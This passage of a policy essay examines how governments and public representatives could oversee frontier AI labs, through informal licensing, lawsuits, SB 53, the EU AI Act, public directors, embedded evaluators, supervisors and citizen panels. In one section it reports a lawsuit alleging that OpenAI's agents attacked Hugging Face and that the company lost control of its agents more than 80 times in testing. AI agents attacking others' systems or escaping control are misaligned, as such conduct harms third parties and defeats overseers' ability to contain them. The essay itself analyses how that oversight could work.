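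In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an analysis in Lawfare, argued that all this amounts to licensing in practice. The incentives support that view. Suppose waiting for the government's review would cost a company $300 million, while releasing the model without waiting would carry a 20% chance that officials find a reason to force a withdrawal, which would cost $2 billion. The expected cost of going ahead is $400 million, so the company waits, as it would if the law required a licence.

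Unlike this informal system, an ordinary licensing system would normally have published criteria, a deadline, written reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal. Under an informal system, officials can be stricter with companies they dislike than with companies they like, and outsiders may never find out. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

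### Charity law and consumer law

OpenAI began as a charity, and American law requires a charity's assets to keep serving its stated purpose. State attorneys general enforce this rule. When OpenAI wanted to restructure its business in 2025, the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could have gone to court to stop it.

Both let it proceed in October 2025 in return for promises, including that the safety committee could stop a release and that the company's directors must put the mission first on safety questions. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, also announced a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California. That promise has little to do with protecting a charity, but officials who can block something valuable can bargain for commitments they could not order.

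OpenAI could have refused by keeping its old structure or fighting in court, but some of its investors had made part of their funding depend on the restructuring. Bonta did not have the same power over Anthropic, Google or Meta, because none of them was a charity.

The California Attorney General sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws much older than modern AI, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. It alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control while knowing its safeguards were inadequate, and that it ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

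OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation. OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A company can often delay this way, but a judge can order it to produce more and punish it if it doesn't.

The fines may matter less than an injunction. California's unfair competition law allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted a violation for every customer who read a misleading statement. With an injunction, the court could dictate how OpenAI contains and monitors its models during testing, before any customer uses them.

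The reach of public nuisance law is uncertain. California cities and counties used it against makers of lead paint, who settled in 2019 for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court refused to extend the state's nuisance law to a drug company's marketing of opioids. An attack on other people's computers may be easier to call a nuisance than the sale of a legal product, because the people affected never chose to deal with the company.

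### Statutes that reach inside the company

Newer laws, such as California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, set duties in advance, so a government does not have to wait for an accident or a company's request to restructure. Both laws affect how a company makes decisions internally.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main companies covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in yearly revenue | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
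| Duties that reach internal decisions | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use; send the state regular summaries of internal-use risks | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and keep the models secure |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
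| Power to stop a model | None stated | The European Commission can restrict it, withdraw it or recall it from the market |

Under SB 53, a company writes its own plan, but the state can fine it for not following the plan. This makes a voluntary promise, such as a rule about when to halt a release, closer to law. The company can still weaken the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons. A $1 million fine is also small for a lab that spends billions on chips. The risk of a larger lawsuit, in which a broken promise would be evidence, may be a stronger deterrent.

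The European fines are more serious. A company with $50 billion in revenue could owe up to $1.5 billion. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents and examine models. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, to December 2027 and August 2028. It left the main duties on the largest models in place.

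The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, so its reach inside a lab is less clear at that stage. A lab that used its strongest model only to build the next one might escape many of the duties. Both laws also use computing power as a rough sign of danger, so a developer that trained an equally capable model with less of it could fall below the thresholds.

Companies have some choice about how to comply with the EU's AI Act. In 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses the code still has the same legal duties, but it must show in some other way that it meets them. A lab can avoid the Act entirely only by keeping its models out of the European market.

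### Party and state inside Chinese firms

American and European officials mostly deal with AI companies from outside, but in China the line between company and state is harder to draw. The Communist Party's rules call for a party branch in any firm with at least three party members, and company law requires firms to support the branch's activities. In state-owned companies, party committees discuss major decisions before the board does. In private companies their role varies, and some do little more than organise study sessions.

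The state sometimes also takes a small stake with special rights. In 2021 a company backed by state bodies bought 1% of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models. The stake allowed it to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. Like the founders' share at Anthropic, the stake gives far more control than its size suggests, but its holder answers to the state.

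China also has formal rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to make sure its output respects "core socialist values", and many must pass a security assessment. A director from a state body may make such rules easier to enforce, because the director can tell managers what officials want before they issue an order. Managers can also use the director to tell officials what the company wants.

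The risks of defying Chinese officials became clear in 2020, when regulators halted the share listing of Ant Group, a payments and lending company, two days before it was due. Its founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised financial regulators in a speech, though their concerns about Ant's lending may also have played a part. Ma later gave up control of the company. Anthropic also faced punishment soon after its chief executive publicly disagreed with American officials, but it won a court order against them within a month. A Chinese company is unlikely to win such an order, because China's courts answer to the Communist Party.

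Liang Wenfeng's 2024 account of DeepSeek, in which researchers mostly picked their own tasks, is some evidence that party officials do not choose each lab's experiments. Press reports in 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely suggest that the state takes more interest once a company becomes important. Outsiders can see party branches and share registers but can rarely tell whether a state-appointed director changed a decision.

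### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In November 2026, after his company's disputes with two government departments, Amodei asked Congress to give the government more power over AI labs. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the labs. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

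Amodei's current request for a law that would bind every frontier lab is consistent with his refusal in February, when he objected to one department's demand for particular uses of his product. Within the United States, at least, such a law would address the labs' complaint that none of them can slow down alone.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971, when he argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it to keep competitors out. If the plan's tests and paperwork cost each lab $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $500 million. The large company might accept the cost if it drove the small one out of the market. It would also have the staff to advise on designing the tests, and could recommend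 ones that its own models pass easily.

Amodei's stake in the plan is a reason to read the details carefully, but it does not show that the plan is wrong. Some parts would hurt Anthropic considerably. A wait before using a much stronger model would most affect companies that have one, and those are more likely to be leading labs than start-ups. Congress could change the plan to exempt companies that are far from the frontier and have the government pay for the tests. If Anthropic opposed those changes, Sacks's charge would be more convincing.

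Under his alternative, which has no statute, the same few companies still have to negotiate with officials over releases, but in private. A large lab with lobbyists in Washington is likely to do better in these talks than a small one. Large labs can therefore capture informal control too, and the public would find it harder to notice.

### What the state needs from the companies

Lindblom argued that governments defer to business because they need its investment. His theory applies to AI labs, but governments also need other things from them.

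A government may depend on an AI company for defence. After calling Anthropic an unacceptable risk, the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude because it could not replace the system overnight. In the February meeting, Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". By April, White House officials were discussing Anthropic's new Mythos model with Amodei, and news reports cited in Lin's order said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. A government that wants early access to a model for cyber defence has a reason to settle its disputes with the model's developer.

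The same needs can make a court more willing to side with the government. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the danger of managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict". So even if dependence on the labs can make officials wary of demanding too much in peacetime, it can also lead judges to allow greater demands during a war.

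Governments also need **expertise**. Most American federal salaries are capped at around $200,000 a year, a small fraction of what a lab may pay a standout researcher. Officials therefore often rely on the company to explain what its model can do and which tests are worth running. The central fear in the Pentagon's case was that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Lin found that this fear was based on a misunderstanding of the technology, which Anthropic could easily have corrected if anyone had asked. California's investigators depend on OpenAI for records of its own failures.

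The third need is **computing**. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. Amazon and Google are also major investors in Anthropic. If an official punishes one AI company, the government's own suppliers may lose money.

Competition between the labs weakens all these constraints. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI and others accepted them. The government's need for AI gives a company much protection only if its product is clearly better than its rivals' or if they refuse too.

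### When a request works like an order

The labs had a legal right to refuse requests that were hard to refuse in practice. No lab was legally required to sign the Pentagon's contract or delay GPT-5.6, but the government making these requests could also restrict exports, cancel unrelated contracts and frighten customers. A request becomes much like an order when the official making it, or another official, can punish a refusal with a power that Congress granted for some other purpose.

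American law sets one limit on government pressure. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in a case about the National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, that officials may not pressure private companies into cutting ties with someone to punish that person's speech. Lin relied on that ruling. But it protects speech, and the D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's refusal of a contract term as something other than speech. If that view prevails, a company that refuses to accept a Pentagon policy in a contract could lose its business with every defence contractor that uses its products for the Pentagon, even though it may freely criticise the policy.

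A company can at least challenge a formal command. Lin could examine Hegseth's designation because Hegseth had to sign a document, cite a law and give reasons, which turned out to be weak. Even then, the company needed the money and the will to sue. When a lab quietly agrees to a request, there is usually no order for a court to review, and people outside the company may not know that anyone made a decision on their behalf.

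## How could the public be represented inside AI companies?

A government outside a company depends heavily on what the company tells it. A public representative inside, with a right to see the records and perhaps a vote, could learn more and act sooner. There are several ways to set this up, which differ in who picks the representative, what the representative can stop, who pays, and who can end the arrangement.

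### Directors appointed for the public

In *Where the Law Ends* (1975), the law professor Christopher Stone proposed that the largest companies have "general public directors", chosen through a government agency rather than by shareholders. He thought the law often reached companies too late, and that bad news inside a big company often failed to reach the top. The public directors would check that the company obeyed the law, listen to employees' complaints and make sure that warnings reached people who could act on them. A company that kept breaking the same law could also get a "special public director", an expert in that problem.

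In 1974, after the securities regulator accused the toy maker Mattel of publishing false accounts, Mattel agreed to fill most of its board with outsiders acceptable to the regulator. California could ask for a similar appointment if OpenAI settles the lawsuit over its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

The United States had also tried public directors on a larger scale. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, to run the American part of a worldwide satellite system. Levin (1965), in *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites*, describes the law as a compromise between giving the system to the telephone companies alone and government ownership. Comsat was a private company with fifteen directors. The president appointed three with the Senate's consent, the telephone and telegraph carriers elected six, and the other shareholders elected six. The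 law, reproduced in JAXA's *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, barred any one carrier from voting for more than three candidates, so AT&T could not fill all six of the carriers' seats.

The proposal for public directors helped to get the law passed. Lee Loevinger, then head of antitrust at the Justice Department, said in an interview for the COMSAT History Project that the bill was nearly stuck in the Senate when he suggested letting the president appoint some of the directors. He thought this probably did as much as anything else to break the deadlock.

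It is harder to find anything the presidential directors achieved afterwards. With three votes out of fifteen, they could decide an issue only if the carriers and the other shareholders disagreed, and the board seldom split. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Jerome Breslow* (1984), Breslow, who had worked in the corporate secretary's office since 1966, says that directors worked by consensus and very rarely recorded a dissent. If a director had doubts, the staff did more work before the vote, so the presidential directors may have changed some proposals without any record of it. But Breslow describes in detail how AT&T persuaded foreign governments to take COMSAT seriously, and mentions the presidential directors only in passing.

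Presidents sometimes gave the seats to people with no obvious claim to speak for the public. The White House nominated George Meany, who led the main federation of American unions, and Frederic Donner, a former chairman of General Motors (The White House, 1975). Ronald Reagan later picked Neal Freeman, a television producer and former Washington editor of the conservative magazine National Review (The American Presidency Project, *Nomination of Neal B. Freeman To Be a Member of the Board*). Meany at least led an organisation with millions of members, but they had not chosen him to sit on the board.

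Divided duties were a problem on the same board. The carriers were Comsat's owners, customers and competitors at once. Ted Westfall, who sat on the board for the carrier ITT, told the COMSAT History Project that this was plainly a conflict of interest. Comsat had a committee to check that its contracts with the carriers were fair to the company. A public director at an AI lab would have a harder conflict to manage, because she would owe loyalty to the company and its stockholders while people outside expected her to protect them. A committee can compare a contract with market prices, but she would have no such benchmark for deciding how much profit to give up for a slightly lower risk of disaster. A law could settle which duty comes first, as OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general did for safety decisions.

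### When banks help to choose their supervisors' bosses

The twelve Federal Reserve Banks, which do much of the work of America's central bank, mix several ways of selecting directors. They also supervise many commercial banks, and those that belong to the system own the Reserve Banks' shares. Each Reserve Bank has nine directors:

- Member banks elect three Class A directors to represent the banks.
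- Member banks also elect three Class B directors to represent the public. These directors cannot work for a bank.
- The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in Washington appoints three Class C directors, also to represent the public, and picks the chair from among them.

The directors choose the Reserve Bank's president, subject to the governors' approval, and the president manages the staff who supervise banks. Until 2010, the banks therefore elected six of the nine people who chose the head of their supervisors. Congress then took this vote away from Class A directors, but the banks still elect three of the six directors who vote. Directors do not handle individual supervisory cases, and the governors can remove a director.

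The criticism grew after the 2008 financial crisis. Stephen Friedman chaired the New York Fed's board as a public director while sitting on Goldman Sachs's board and owning its shares. That broke the eligibility rules once Goldman became a bank holding company in September 2008. The New York Fed asked for a waiver, and Friedman bought more Goldman shares while the request was pending. He resigned in May 2009, saying he had done nothing wrong.

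In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed while its chief executive was a director of the San Francisco Fed. Supervisors had 31 open findings against the bank, about three times as many as for similar banks, but had been slow to force changes. Nobody has shown that the chief executive's seat made supervisors more lenient, but it made their slowness look worse.

The AI labs may soon help to design their own overseer. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before deployment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that American stockbrokers pay for and that can fine or expel them. If the labs also elected the "public" members of such a body, it would have the same weakness as the Fed's Class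 B seats, which are meant to represent the public but are filled by a vote of the member banks.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Later that month, executives of six companies, including Google, Meta and the chip maker NVIDIA, promised in a document to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that President Trump unveiled the document and that the promises were voluntary.

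Testing a model from outside shows little about how a lab uses it internally. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore recommends that evaluators start by examining how the lab monitors its own agents, what it allows them to access, and how well its models are aligned. The evaluators would work continuously, publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and have a clear way to escalate their concerns.

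AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets conditions for evaluators' independence. Labs should not own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them. Evaluators should control what they publish and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. A flat fee from the lab would meet these conditions, but the lab could still decline to renew the contract after a harsh report. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds some less obvious conflicts, since an assessor who used to work at a lab may still own its shares, and another may hope to work there next.

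Even specialists struggle to evaluate AI systems. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less reliable as tests move from one model to several agents working together. "It's a mess," she said. A lab can also ignore good findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in the lab's decisions. Apollo is one of the four organisations that OpenAI has let in, so it has a reason to want more influence, but the warning seems right.

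### Supervisors who can stop things

Rosenbacke and colleagues would turn the evaluators into supervisors by giving them independent funding and the authority to order a stop. All participating labs would pay into one fund, run by an independent body that does not yet exist. If five labs each paid $20 million a year, a lab that left would reduce the fund by a fifth, whereas a lab that pays its own evaluators can withdraw all the money it gives them.

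A supervisor would first raise a concern with a named senior person at the lab, then with the board and finally with the independent body, and each step would have a time limit. One person, whom the lab could not dismiss, could stop the lab from starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability or letting agents work outside a closed test environment. Emergency stops would be short unless the independent body extended them, and the lab could appeal. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they may benefit if the idea spreads.

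Rosenbacke and colleagues think a supervision contract would be enough to start with, and give a precedent from banking. Before the Federal Reserve existed, New York's banks shared a clearing house that inspected members rumoured to be in trouble and could expel them. Expulsion hurt because banks used the clearing house to settle payments with each other. A lab that quit its contract just before a valuable training run would lose nothing comparable, unless its cloud providers, insurers and customers had made supervision a condition of doing business. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that only a law would bind an unwilling lab.

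Amodei has also pointed to bank supervision as a model. But supervisors with strong powers may not use them, as happened at the Swiss bank Credit Suisse. The Swiss government appoints the board of the financial regulator, FINMA, and the firms it supervises must pay for it even if they dislike its decisions. By its own count, FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that needed action, 113 of which it judged to be high or critical risks. It reprimanded the bank and ordered changes, but never used its strongest power, revoking the bank's licence. In March 2023 customers rushed to withdraw their money, and over one weekend the Swiss authorities arranged for a rival, UBS, to take over the bank.

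FINMA later asked for more powers, including the power to impose fines. More powers may help, but FINMA did not use the strongest one it already had, which was to close the bank. Closing a bank with more than 200 billion francs in deposits could have set off the panic that FINMA wanted to prevent. Delaying a training run for two weeks is much less drastic, and OpenAI has voluntarily paused work twice. A supervisor with the power to order such delays could use it fairly often. If its only power were to shut down the whole lab, it would probably hesitate as FINMA did.

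Public funding does not rule out capture, either. A 2009 review of the New York Fed, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up. Rosenbacke and colleagues would limit supervisors to fixed terms and make them wait before taking a job at a lab. Moving supervisors between labs every few years might help too, although they would need time to learn each new lab's systems.

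Confidentiality makes capture harder to notice. American bank supervisors normally keep their findings secret, and the public learned of the 31 findings at Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank had failed. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing who made each major decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened, while the supervisor keeps the evidence confidential. Outsiders could then see how often a lab overrode objections without learning how to build its models.

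### Asking a sample of citizens

A random sample of people is more likely to resemble the public than directors and supervisors, who are rarely typical members of it. In a well-drawn sample of 1,000 people, the share who hold a given view is usually within about three percentage points of the share in the whole population. Lobbyists also cannot know in advance who will be in the sample.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot. The principles they favoured overlapped by about half with the company's own. Anthropic trained a small model on each set. The model trained on the public's principles was less biased on a test about social groups and about as capable as the other. Anthropic kept its own principles for its products, but for its Claude 3 models it added one from the exercise,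 on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it replaced these principles with a much longer document, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test ways of collecting public views. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge sample answers, and compared their judgments with its own rules for how models should behave. The judgments mostly matched the rules. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some rules but rejected other changes, such as letting its models tailor political material more freely to particular groups.

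Meta has run larger exercises with researchers at Stanford. More than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality in 2022, and 1,545 people from four countries discussed chatbots in 2023. Participants read briefings, talked in small groups and questioned experts, so they knew more than ordinary survey respondents. But Meta did not promise to follow their advice, and it is hard to trace any particular product decision to it.

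From 2009, Facebook let users vote on changes to its policies, and the result was binding if at least 30% of them took part. In December 2012, about 670,000 people voted, 88% of them against the company's latest changes. Because turnout was less than 0.1% of a billion users, Facebook went ahead with the changes, which included abolishing the votes.

A panel chosen by lot would avoid the turnout problem because it needs only a few hundred people. So far, the companies have chosen the questions, and they have mostly asked how a chatbot should behave rather than whether to build a more powerful one. A panel could have a limited but real power, such as delaying a release by a month after hearing from the lab and its evaluators. It would need to see some of the company's secrets, as jurors do in trade secret cases.

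### Public shares

A government can also hold a "golden share" in a company, a single share that lets the state block certain decisions. Britain kept golden shares in many companies it privatised in the 1980s, mainly to prevent foreign takeovers. In 2025 the American government took one in US Steel before allowing a Japanese company to buy the steelmaker. It lets the president appoint one director and veto decisions such as closing certain plants. Within months, officials reportedly used the share to keep work going at a plant in Illinois. Such a veto can protect jobs, but a president could also use one to punish an AI company that criticised the government.

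An ordinary stake may give a government much less control. Also in 2025, the government acquired about 10% of the chip maker Intel, but it got no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most matters. At Anthropic, even a government that bought every A share would have only 49.9% of the general vote, because the founders' single share carries the rest.

Most proposals for public stakes in AI companies aim to share the profits. In 2021 Altman suggested that large American companies pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their value, in shares, into a fund for all adult citizens. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Such a fund could make a government less cautious. If the fund owned 10% of a company worth $1 trillion, a safety delay that cut the share price by 5% would cost the fund $5 billion. A golden share with no claim on profits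 would not create this conflict of interest.

| Who acts for the public | Who selects them | What they can stop alone | Who pays | Who can remove them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comsat's presidential directors | The president, with the Senate's consent | Nothing | Comsat | The president could decline to reappoint them |
| A Reserve Bank's Class C directors | The Board of Governors | Nothing | The Reserve Bank | The Board of Governors |
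| Evaluators the labs promised in 2026 | The lab | Nothing | The lab or donors | The lab, by ending access |
| Supervisors proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues | An independent body | Listed training runs, releases and uses of agents | A fund shared by the labs | The independent body, but not the lab |
| FINMA | The Swiss government appoints its board | A bank's business, in the extreme case | The firms it supervises | The Swiss government |
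| Surveyed citizens | The company and its research partners | Nothing | The company | The company can stop asking |
| Holder of the US Steel golden share | Voters, when they elect the president | Listed decisions | Taxpayers | Voters, at an election |

### One country's public

All of Comsat's directors had to be American citizens, even though the satellites served people around the world. An amendment recorded by JAXA kept that rule. Other countries had a say through Intelsat, the international consortium that owned the satellites, where each member's votes depended on how much it had invested. Comsat started with about 61% of the votes, and its share fell as more countries joined. From 1973, no member could have more than 40%.

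The other countries had bargaining power because a satellite call needs a ground station at each end. Comsat could not succeed without their cooperation, as COMSAT History Project interviewees recalled. A lab in San Francisco can offer a model in most countries without that cooperation. Large markets such as the European Union can threaten to block the model, but Kenya has much less leverage, and votes based on investment would not help it much either.

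Surveys can include people everywhere, but a small one gives only a rough estimate of opinion in each country. OpenAI's survey had 1,000 participants, about 50 per country, and even a random sample of 50 can easily miss the national view by 14 percentage points. A supervisor appointed in Washington could protect people abroad by stopping a dangerous training run, but could also endanger them by wrongly letting one go ahead. Foreign governments could have the right to see the supervisor's findings and object before an approval took effect, which would not require a worldwide vote.
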